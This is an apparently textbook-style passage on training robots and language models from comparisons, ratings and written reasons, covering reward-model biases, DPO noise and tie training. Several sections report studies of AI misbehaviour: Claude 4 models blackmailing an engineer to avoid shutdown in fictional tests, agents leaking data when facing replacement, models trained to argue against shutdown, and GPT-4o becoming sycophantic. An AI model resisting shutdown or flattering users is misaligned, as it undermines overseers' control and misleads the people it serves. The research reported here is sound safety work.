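A program generated every judgement and reason in these experiments. In the cube tasks, the reason was always correct and named the one feature that mattered. A person might mention something secondary, such as how smoothly the arm moved, or even the spurious cue.

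### Reasons from real people

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, asked ten people to teach a real robot arm to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan. In one condition, people compared two clips. In the other, they watched one clip and typed what should change, such as "move farther from the stove". The system treated each sentence as a preference for an imaginary clip that differed from the real one in the way described. Applying the choice-set idea to sentences, it also assumed that the person considered this change more useful than the others they could have asked for.

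Each person gave 20 answers in each condition. Sentences took 11.3% less time per answer than comparisons, including typing, and led to significantly better ratings of the learned behaviour over the session. Nine people found sentences time-efficient, while only one said the same of comparisons, but more people found comparisons convenient (eight, versus six for sentences). The system had an advantage because the researchers had already trained it on sentences about speed, the pan and picking up the spoon, which people were likely to mention. It couldn't interpret remarks about objects missing from that training.

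A person can also name an aspect of the behaviour first and then compare clips on it. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had people judge the same two clips separately on aspects such as speed, hygiene and quality of placement. If one robot plates toast with its gripper and another uses a spatula but drops the toast, a single overall verdict doesn't show what the person liked about either. The reward model learned a score for each named aspect, and the policy received all the scores as part of its instruction.

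| Real-robot task | Success with overall comparisons | Success with separate aspects |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 19% | 81% |

The researchers collected more overall comparisons to make up for the extra answers per pair, though they couldn't fully match the number for the shorts. The bowl task favours the new method because the aspects named the individual bowls. Without that task, the averages are 39% and 73%. Each method had 20 trials on each task. People invented their own aspects only for the toast task, and the researchers chose the aspects in advance for the other three.

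Neither study planted a spurious cue, so they don't show whether people's reasons protect a reward model as well as programmed ones do. A simulated test by Torne and colleagues comes closest to testing this. In the recordings, a robot placed a nut quickly only on the left peg, but slowly on both pegs. When asked for the right peg and high speed, the policy trained on separate aspects took 253 time steps, against 392 for one trained on overall comparisons. It had learned to treat speed separately from the peg that usually went with it. The slow placements on the left peg may have made this possible, because asking about two features separately gives the same answer when they always occur together.

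### Checking a reward model

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) surveys roughly 150 systems that score robot behaviour and finds that researchers validate them in three ways: by measuring agreement with human labels, the performance of a policy trained on the scores, or how well the system withstands a search for inputs it scores wrongly. The reward models for reaching, feeding and scratching agreed well with human labels, but policies trained on their scores performed badly.

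One way to check a learned reward is to train a policy on it, have a person compare the policy's attempts with good demonstrations, and see whether the reward model's scores agree with the person's judgements. This takes only a few judgements, and they cover behaviour that the original pairs may not have included. Testing reward models only on behaviour similar to their training data can make the worse model look better. In one comparison by Tien and colleagues, a larger network matched the true reward better than a smaller one on the training attempts, but worse on the behaviour that reinforcement learning produced.

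After finding the error, the researchers tried two ways to fix it, and neither worked. They trained a second network to recognize behaviour unlike that in the training data and penalized the policy for such behaviour, but the policy learned to exploit that network as well, and performance got worse. They also collected new comparisons as the policy learned. In each of 50 rounds, they compared ten of its latest attempts with one another and with the old ones, then updated the reward model and the policy. The policy still performed poorly, but each round trained the reward model only briefly, so a more thorough version might work better.

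## Collecting comparisons and ratings for language models

Raters can usually see whether a robot's spoon reached the mouth when they compare two clips, but they often can't tell whether written answers are true. Suppose a user asks whether coffee raises blood pressure. One answer is two correct sentences. The other is three times as long, uses bullet points, sounds more certain, agrees with the user's guess and contains a mistake. A rater with a few minutes per pair can't read the medical studies and has to judge by what is visible. Because the answers differ in at least five ways, the rater's choice could teach a reward model to favour any of those features.

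*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models trained on human feedback became more persuasive without becoming more correct.

### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) investigates which features reward models rely on, using pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature: length, structure (formatting as a list), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

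To make each pair, GPT-4o rewrote an ordinary answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites and left out the original. Rewriting can change an answer in unintended ways, and with this method both answers in the pair have been rewritten.

Each feature had 100 pairs, and three people judged every pair. Three of the researchers judged the pairs for vagueness, because that required specialist knowledge. Four reward models and three chat models also judged the same pairs. The reward models were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons.

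On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. The reward models chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on 48.5% of pairs, so the reward models agreed with people about jargon no more often than expected by chance.

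The reward models also chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They chose the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of those pairs. Reward models and people also chose sycophantic answers at similar overall rates, but they disagreed on 40.6% of individual pairs. The chat models chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time, so replacing human raters with a chat model could make sycophancy worse.

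The human majority is a weak standard for some of these features, because another three people might well have reversed many of its verdicts. The published agreement rates imply that all three people agreed on about 57% of the vagueness pairs, but on only 22% of the sycophancy pairs and 16% of the length pairs. Three people choosing at random between two options would all agree 25% of the time, and somewhat less often if they could also declare a tie, as these raters could.

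Comparing reward models with people can't reveal a bias they share. If people choose lists because lists look organized, a reward model that gives lists higher scores will seem well calibrated.

### How a small imbalance becomes a firm preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one answer was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

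Even a slight imbalance in annotators' choices can have a large effect. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 54.4% preference for one kind of answer corresponds to a score advantage of only 0.18, but the reward model will score that kind of answer higher every time two answers are otherwise equal. The preference can therefore decide all the close cases, and reinforcement learning will then push the policy towards it.

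The results for jargon also show why annotators' choices in ordinary data can mislead. Annotators slightly favoured jargon in the Skywork data, but people clearly disliked it in the rewritten pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon was easier to notice once they had isolated it. Another plausible explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with real expertise, which the annotators were rewarding.

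The imbalance explains only part of the problem. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people on the same rewritten pairs. The researchers didn't train new reward models on balanced data, which would have directly tested whether the imbalance caused the bias.

### Training reward models against a feature

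To correct this, they added comparisons in which the answer with the feature loses. They took Skywork pairs where neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary comparisons. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

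| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the evidence of improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

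The method always trains the reward model against the feature, which works when the model chooses answers with that feature far more often than people do. The reward models already chose structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones slightly less often, so training them against these features risked overcorrection. A designer should therefore measure how people respond to a feature before training against it. The study also didn't train a policy on the repaired reward models, so it doesn't show whether such a policy would write less jargon.

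### Ratings and comparisons can disagree

Raters can also score one answer at a time. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and comparisons of the same answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen people rated single answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared pairs. GPT-3.5 did both tasks. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons, so that an answer rated 5 beats one rated 4.

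| Ratings against direct comparisons | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Comparisons and ratings conflicted in about 59% of the cases that humans judged, mostly because one format produced a tie and the other didn't. When both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

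Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. Within the comparison format, a fourth annotator agreed with the verdict of the other three 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, verdicts from the two formats agreed 63.1% of the time. Verdicts that combine several people should agree more often than that, so the format may still matter, but the human data can't show how much. The GPT-3.5 results are clearer because the same judge used both formats.

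The annotators' written explanations suggest how the feedback format might change a judgement. One task asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, and both answers broke the rules. Annotators who rated each answer on its own checked it against the instructions, and they gave the longer answer 2 out of 7 and the shorter one 4. Most annotators who compared the two answers preferred the longer one. One said it made more sense, and another called the shorter one boring. However, this is a single example, and different people did the rating and the comparing, so the format may not explain the difference.

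Bansal and colleagues next trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against those of a stronger model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
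|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

The model trained on comparisons did much better than the one trained on ratings when people compared answers, but no better when they rated them. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the second row shows no real difference. With another type of reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge, the ranking reversed between formats: the model trained on comparisons led by 47.3% to 43.9% under comparisons and trailed by 42.0% to 47.7% under ratings. Testing a model in the format used to train it may therefore partly measure how well it has adapted to that format.

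Tripathi and colleagues later found that style sways comparisons more easily than ratings. They had four language models judge pairs of answers, then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordy or flattering. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases when the models compared the pair, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately.

A second test used pairs of answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well. When the models scored each answer separately, the scores tied in 85–93% of cases. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2–7%, although ties were allowed and the prompt asked only about the instructions. A judge that picks a winner between two answers that are equally good on the stated criterion must be using something else to decide.

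Style may affect scores less partly because scores are coarse, which would also make them miss small differences in quality. The judges here were language models, so the size of the effect in people is uncertain. Comparisons are still useful for fine distinctions if raters have a clear criterion and can declare a tie.

### When the user is the judge

We should expect a learner to become sycophantic if its feedback depends on pleasing the judge. The classic study is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). Later researchers cite it for the finding that sycophancy persists in models trained with human feedback.

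A much larger case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the effect.

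Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while user feedback scores it 2 points above. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the flattering answer ends up 0.4 points behind. At 30% it is 0.1 behind, and at 40% it is 0.2 ahead. Starting from 20%, two changes that each add 10 percentage points would pass if tested separately but produce flattery when combined.

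The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the product. These users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the users' response. If feedback from a channel rewards flattery during training, the flattering model will also score well when tested through that channel.

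A thumbs-up is a rating of a single answer, the format that was less affected by style in the experiments by Tripathi and colleagues. But their judges had a stated criterion and no stake in the answer, while a ChatGPT user rates an answer about their own plans or opinions and may click for any reason. The people in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, who chose sycophantic answers only about half the time, were also judging replies to someone else's opinion. Raters without a stake may therefore be a useful check on feedback from users.

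OpenAI's account is an early assessment by the company responsible. It doesn't include an experiment that removes only the thumbs signal, so the signal's contribution to the problem is unknown.

### Random mistakes and mistakes that favour length

A careless click and a weakness for long answers can both give the worse answer a win, but they have different effects on what a model learns. Much of the theory about this concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. DPO treats an answer's score as a measure of how much more likely training has made it:

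$$r(x, y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model before training, and $\lambda$ is a constant. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit these scores to the comparisons.

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analysed noise from labels that flip at random and from close calls that people decide almost by chance. They proved that accuracy on new comparisons can stay close to perfect even with many flipped labels, if the data are plentiful and the model represents the two kinds of example very differently. When the two kinds are harder to tell apart, the data needed grow at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of flipped labels. With 20% flipped, that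 means about 2.8 times as many comparisons as with none.

To test the effect of label noise, researchers flipped up to half the labels in data about two behaviours and trained Llama models on the result. The models stayed accurate at a higher noise rate for the behaviour whose examples they separated better. But accuracy on new comparisons is a limited measure, since some robots failed even though their reward models were accurate.

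Errors that favour one feature have a different effect from random errors. Suppose each pair has one better answer, which is equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one. In one dataset, 20% of the labels flip at random. In the other, raters decide 20% of the pairs by length and judge the rest correctly.

| Dataset | Better answer wins if it is longer | Better answer wins if it is shorter | Correct labels overall |
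|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random flips | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% decided by length | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The second dataset has half as many errors, because the longer answer is sometimes the better one, but it trains the model to favor longer answers. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximation for the weight a simple DPO model gives to each feature. If the two answers always differ by one unit in quality and one unit in length, and these differences vary independently, each feature's weight is about twice the average difference in that feature between the winning and losing answers.

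With random flips, the winner is better in 80% of pairs and worse in 20%, an average difference of 0.6, so quality gets a weight of 1.2. The winner is longer in half the pairs, so length gets a weight of 0. In the second dataset, quality gets a weight of 1.6, but the winner is longer in 60% of pairs and shorter in 40%, so length gets a weight of 0.4. An answer one unit worse can then win by being more than four units longer, and a language model can easily add length.

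With more data, the weight on length settles at 0 in the first dataset but at 0.4 in the second. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple models, collecting more comparisons from the same source does not remove the error caused by a spurious cue.

To detect a bias towards length, a designer can have experts carefully verify a sample of pairs, then calculate the raters' error rate separately for pairs where the longer answer was better and pairs where the shorter one was. Random mistakes give similar rates (20% and 20% in the table), while a bias towards length gives different ones (0% and 20%). The biased dataset has the lower overall error rate, so a designer who compared only overall rates would choose the wrong dataset.

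Software that produces comparisons can introduce the same kind of bias. If the winning answer always comes from one model and the losing answer from another, any consistent difference between the two models' answers predicts the winner. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a model trained on such data got better at telling winners from losers without a matching improvement in its own answers. Drawing answers from many models makes this less likely.

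### Adding pairs with no better answer

One way to make a model rely less on a spurious feature, such as length, is to add ties to the training data. These are pairs of equally good answers that differ in that feature, with each winner picked by a coin toss. The feature can't predict the toss, so a model that relies on it does worse on these pairs, and training reduces its reliance.

In the example above, adding as many ties as there are ordinary comparisons would reduce the weight on length from 0.4 to 0.2 if the answers in each tie differed in length by one unit. The weight on quality would stay at 1.6. If the answers in each tie differed by three units, the weight on length would fall to 0.04, because the effect grows with the square of the difference.

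Some ties are therefore much more useful than others, and *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) develops ways to choose them. The methods first train a model on the ordinary comparisons, then calculate the gap $m$ between the scores it gives to the two answers in each candidate tie. The strength of the correction is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, which is zero when the two scores are equal and levels off when the gap is large. The simplest method keeps the ties with the largest gaps and trains a new model on those and the original comparisons.

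They tested this on the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model, using two tasks with planted cues. In the first, the model had to recommend the better of two hotels. Quality depended on price, distance, star rating and a small random term, but in training the better hotels usually also had newer buildings, larger lobbies and other irrelevant advantages. In the second, safe answers usually contained more of a certain emoji than unsafe ones. The tests reversed both patterns. With 500 selected ties, accuracy was 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% with 500 randomly chosen ties.

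Testing with a reversed cue can make a repair look better than it is, because a model that has learned to distrust large lobbies would also do well. The researchers therefore also tested with cues that carried no information. In their simplest simulation, accuracy on that test was 71.0% without ties, 77.1% with 100 random ties and 80.2% with 100 selected ones. Using all 500 ties gave 81.1%, so selection mainly saves computation. On comparisons like those in training, where the cue still helped, using all the ties lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.2%.

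The main difficulty is making pairs of answers that are equally good. Removing an emoji leaves an answer as good as before, and in the hotel task the researchers had themselves decided which details didn't matter. But shortening a medical explanation may remove something the reader needs. If the longer version is better, calling the pair a tie teaches the model to ignore part of what makes an answer good.

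How training handles ties also matters. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translation and summarization worse, while versions of DPO with a separate probability for ties avoided this decline. Instead of breaking ties at random, *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) deliberately chooses the less favoured style and weights that choice to cancel the average bias in the original pairs. In the length example, this would bring the weight on length to zero, whereas breaking ties at random only shrinks it. But the method requires a good estimate of the bias, and too strong a correction would teach the model to prefer short answers.

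Ties also depend on someone who can recognize when two answers are equally good. In the discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a commenter imagines raters who can judge only how good an answer looks after careful reading. Training on their ties would make a model rely less on what impresses at a glance, but the model could still learn to make mistakes that careful readers miss.

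## Choosing between examples, comparisons and written reasons for language models

To make a language model answer medical questions carefully, a designer can write good answers for it to copy, mark the better of two answers, or explain what makes an answer good. Spurious cues affect the first two channels differently. If every example answer happens to include a date, a model that copies them will learn to include dates. A model trained on comparisons will learn to favor dates only if the winning answers contain them more often than the losing ones.

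### Examples and comparisons with planted cues

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, came close to directly testing these two channels. They planted cues in nine datasets and trained Llama models of three sizes on each, using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning with text, used only the good answers, while DPO also used the rejected ones. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) learns from single answers marked as good or bad. Each dataset came in two versions, with the cue in 10% or 90% of the items.

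There were two kinds of cue. With "feature ambiguity", good answers contained something irrelevant that bad answers lacked, such as a date or the word "number". With "distributional narrowness", the data covered only a small part of the task. For example, the answers to all the affected arithmetic problems were between 1 and 5, or the accepted reply to every affected question about a document was "no answer".

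The table shows average accuracy on ordinary test questions, first with 10% of the data affected and then with 90%.

| Task and planted cue | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, certain words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents, certain words | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
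| Documents, dates | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents, answer always late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Documents, always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

In the other two instruction datasets, most scores were close to zero, so they reveal little.

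Fine-tuning did best on documents, and the other two methods did best on arithmetic. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that copying a whole answer helps a model attend to the document, while contrasting right and wrong solutions improves its arithmetic. But these gaps already existed with 10% of the data affected, so they mostly reflect how well each method taught the task. The change in score from 10% to 90% is a better measure of the cue's effect, and fine-tuning was the least stable. Its score fell 36 points when nearly every accepted answer was "no answer" and rose 10 when nearly all the arithmetic answers were small, while DPO's score never changed by more than 3 points.

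These results don't establish that comparisons protect a model from spurious cues. Fine-tuning went through the data three times and DPO only once, and fine-tuning's learning rate (the size of each adjustment) was nearly seven times as high. DPO's scores on the document questions were almost the same whichever cue the data contained, which we would expect if training had barely changed the models. Scores from before training would help settle whether it had, but the results table doesn't include them. Each combination of model, dataset and method was also run only once.

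The channel and the method therefore changed together. A fairer test would train a model with each method until the models had moved equally far from their starting point. It would also count how often each model used the cue, because a model that answers correctly but adds a pointless date still passes an accuracy test.

### Adding reasons to good examples

The AI company Anthropic turned to written reasons after training on examples gave disappointing results. Its Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which was nearly all ordinary chat, while the tests made the model an agent with tools and a goal. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other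 than Claude. Both findings suggest that good conduct had become partly tied to features that accompanied it in training, such as the chat format and the name Claude.

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant always declined the harmful action. In a second dataset, the assistant also always declined, but discussed its ethical obligations too. The researchers prompted these discussions by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote, then removed the instructions before training. In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The table shows how often the trained model took the harmful action, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

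| Further training | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas, right conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas, right conduct with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the last figure as zero, but the paper's more detailed results imply about 1%. Hidden reasoning was switched off, so the reasoning in these datasets was the explanation a user would see.

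The advice data used about 28 times fewer tokens than the largest set of dilemmas and looked much less like the tests. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score in an automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour, which neither dataset had targeted. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not in the audit, so it mainly made the problem harder to detect.

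What the explanations said evidently mattered a great deal to these results. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude was given the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles and rewrote each answer. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, barely below the 22% before training, even though the unrewritten answers were also advice about dilemmas and came from a model instructed to follow those principles. Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models with its own tests, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results.

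### Same examples, different values

Reasons can also come before the examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on synthetic documents about a "model spec", a description of how the model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of that behaviour.

Their simplest experiment used cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a broader taste for cheap and accessible things, or for American ones. The researchers gave one Llama model documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and another model documents that attributed them to attachment to America. Both models then trained on the same cheese examples. Afterwards, the first preferred affordable items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

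This is the large red box again, and Bayes' rule shows why the documents could decide the outcome. For two possible values $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{examples, documents})}{P(B \mid \text{examples, documents})} = \frac{P(\text{examples} \mid A)}{P(\text{examples} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A \mid \text{documents})}{P(B \mid \text{documents})}.$$

Both values predict the cheese examples equally well, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the documents alone determine which value is more likely. If the documents make affordability nine times as likely as patriotism, it remains nine times as likely after the cheese examples.

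A neural network doesn't literally do this calculation. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese examples applied the values less consistently. The models seem to have learned from the examples to act on values that the documents only described.

The researchers then applied the method to an email agent that discovers it may be replaced and has a chance to leak data or endanger an employee. Combining documents and examples reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. With reasoned examples but no documents, the rates were 48% and 14%. The agent's situation was new because the fine-tuning examples were short conversations, but the subject was less new because the spec dealt specifically with self-preservation and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. With enough reasoned examples, one model did about as well without the documents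 as with them.

### Explanations or more rules

Li, Wichers and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and a third instead added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced harmful actions. They also reduced how often models reinterpreted a safety rule to justify causing harm. In one model, this rate fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and 12% with subrules. In the other, it fell from 6% to 0% with reasons and 2% with subrules. Much of the benefit therefore came from saying more about each rule, and reasons were better than subrules mainly at preventing misreadings.

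Anthropic relies on explanations in practice. In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, the company writes that it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules and tries to explain the rules it does set. It hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out such rules itself and to act well where they don't apply. Kutasov and colleagues turned the constitution into training documents and added fictional stories about AIs that behave well, which together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they hadn't fully taken on the character in the documents.

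Documents can also create unwanted links between behaviours. For *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 documents about a fictitious character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. A model trained on these documents showed neither behaviour at first. The researchers then fine-tuned it on harmless science explanations in the duck's style, and it began telling users to let their friendships go. Across three characters and two models, the unwanted behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, but never after the same fine-tuning without the documents.

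The link could also span two sets of documents. When one set paired the duck style with discouraging friendships, and another paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky, training on the duck style alone led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers. This supports the mechanism behind the cheese result and means that a designer can't find every such link by reading documents one at a time.

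*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a mostly negative result. OpenAI researchers trained a model on about 340 million tokens of documents in which AIs choose a good action and explain why, then taught it to reason about mathematics and code. The documents improved its answers to multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. On realistic chats and agent tasks, the model did no better overall than one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. The documents may have had so little effect because no examples of good conduct followed them, and because they described fictional AIs instead of the model's own principles.

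### What a written reason adds

Written reasons could help because they supply missing information, make the training text longer, or come from writers who also write better answers. Their format might also matter. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) studies the question in small models, where the researchers could change one factor at a time.

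Researchers fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on 150 arithmetic problems with boxed final answers, then asked it about gifts, food and technical problems. They wanted it to box every answer.

| First sentence of each training answer | Non-mathematical answers in a box |
|---|---|
| None added | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
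| A remark that this is one question from a larger set | 62.5% |

The examples fit two rules, "box the answers to mathematics problems" and "box all answers", and the added statement supplies the missing information by specifying which one is right. It doesn't justify boxing, so it is a reason only in a loose sense. A few boxed answers about gifts would probably have resolved the ambiguity as well.

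The effect of the irrelevant sentences is harder to explain, because they didn't mention boxes but still raised the rate by 11 to 52 percentage points, depending on the sentence. The remark about a larger set may make any question look like an exercise with a formatted answer. Whatever the cause, a study that compares answers with and without reasons should include a control with other text of the same length. Otherwise, researchers may attribute to the reason an effect that almost any extra sentence would have had.

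Two further experiments trained models to show concern for animals or to argue against being shut down. Both behaviours were strongest when the answers gave explicit reasons for them, and weaker when a rewriter had replaced those reasons with practical ones, such as avoiding mess. In the shutdown experiment, some of the practical reasons still supported the same behaviour. The comparison shows that relevant reasons led to stronger behaviour than less relevant ones, but leaves open how either would compare with no reasons.

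Anthropic's results could be due to better answers rather than the written reasons, because the rewriting step that lowered harmful actions from 19% to about 1% may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it. The amount of training text can't explain the results, since 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas.

Kutasov and colleagues came closest to changing only the format. They turned each document about the constitution into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with lightly reworded text from the document. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models mostly learn facts from documents and habits from chats. A chat full of unfamiliar claims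 may therefore teach the assistant to make things up.

Reasons have helped in robotics too. In *RoboTalk* (2026), a model that learned to write a rationale before each robot command did better on unseen tasks than one trained on commands alone, but slightly worse on the tasks it had practised. However, the two started from different versions of the same model. The reasons attached to robot comparisons of large and small cubes helped less when the training tasks varied the colours. This fits the idea that reasons mainly supply information the examples lack.

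None of these experiments separates all four explanations. An experiment that did would use identical answers in three conditions, with a true reason, an irrelevant sentence of equal length, or nothing added. It would then test cases where the reason and the surface cue imply different answers. Until someone runs that experiment, the missing-information explanation has the best support, because it explains both the box and the cheese results.

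### Lost ability and lessons that fade

A stronger model usually writes the reasons, but de la Fuente and Conmy found that this can damage the model being trained. They tested a published Qwen model that Li, Wichers and colleagues had fine-tuned on examples with reasoning written by Claude. It scored 46% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with about 70% for the original model. Part of the loss in such models came from answers that never reached a conclusion.

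The drop in GPQA accuracy depended on which model rewrote the training text, not on the reasons themselves. In the animal and shutdown experiments, the researchers had either GPT-4.1 or the small model itself rewrite the same first drafts to bring out the reasons. Accuracy was about 73% before training. It fell to 57–60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or a stronger Claude model, but only to 67–69% with the small model's own. Rewrites by a larger model from the same family did as little harm as the small model's own, so the damage seems to come from unfamiliar writing rather than the teacher's strength. However, the small model's rewrites taught the intended behaviour less strongly than GPT-4.1's.

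Mixing the two kinds of text avoided most of the trade-off. The researchers combined 9,963 of Claude's examples with 2,956 of the Qwen model's own answers to unrelated questions. This gave a GPQA accuracy of 69% and a harmful action rate of 4%, compared with a rate of 40% or more in the original model. When they instead added the model's own answers after the other training, accuracy recovered to 71%, but the harmful action rate returned to 41%.

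Ordinary later training can weaken a lesson, whatever channel taught it. The researchers continued training two published models on harmless, unrelated questions. At the worst point, the model trained only on examples had lost 88% of its improvement, while the model trained on the documents first had lost 39%. These figures come from one run each, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. At Anthropic, the effect of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was a much easier test than training on unrelated data.

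### When examples teach too much

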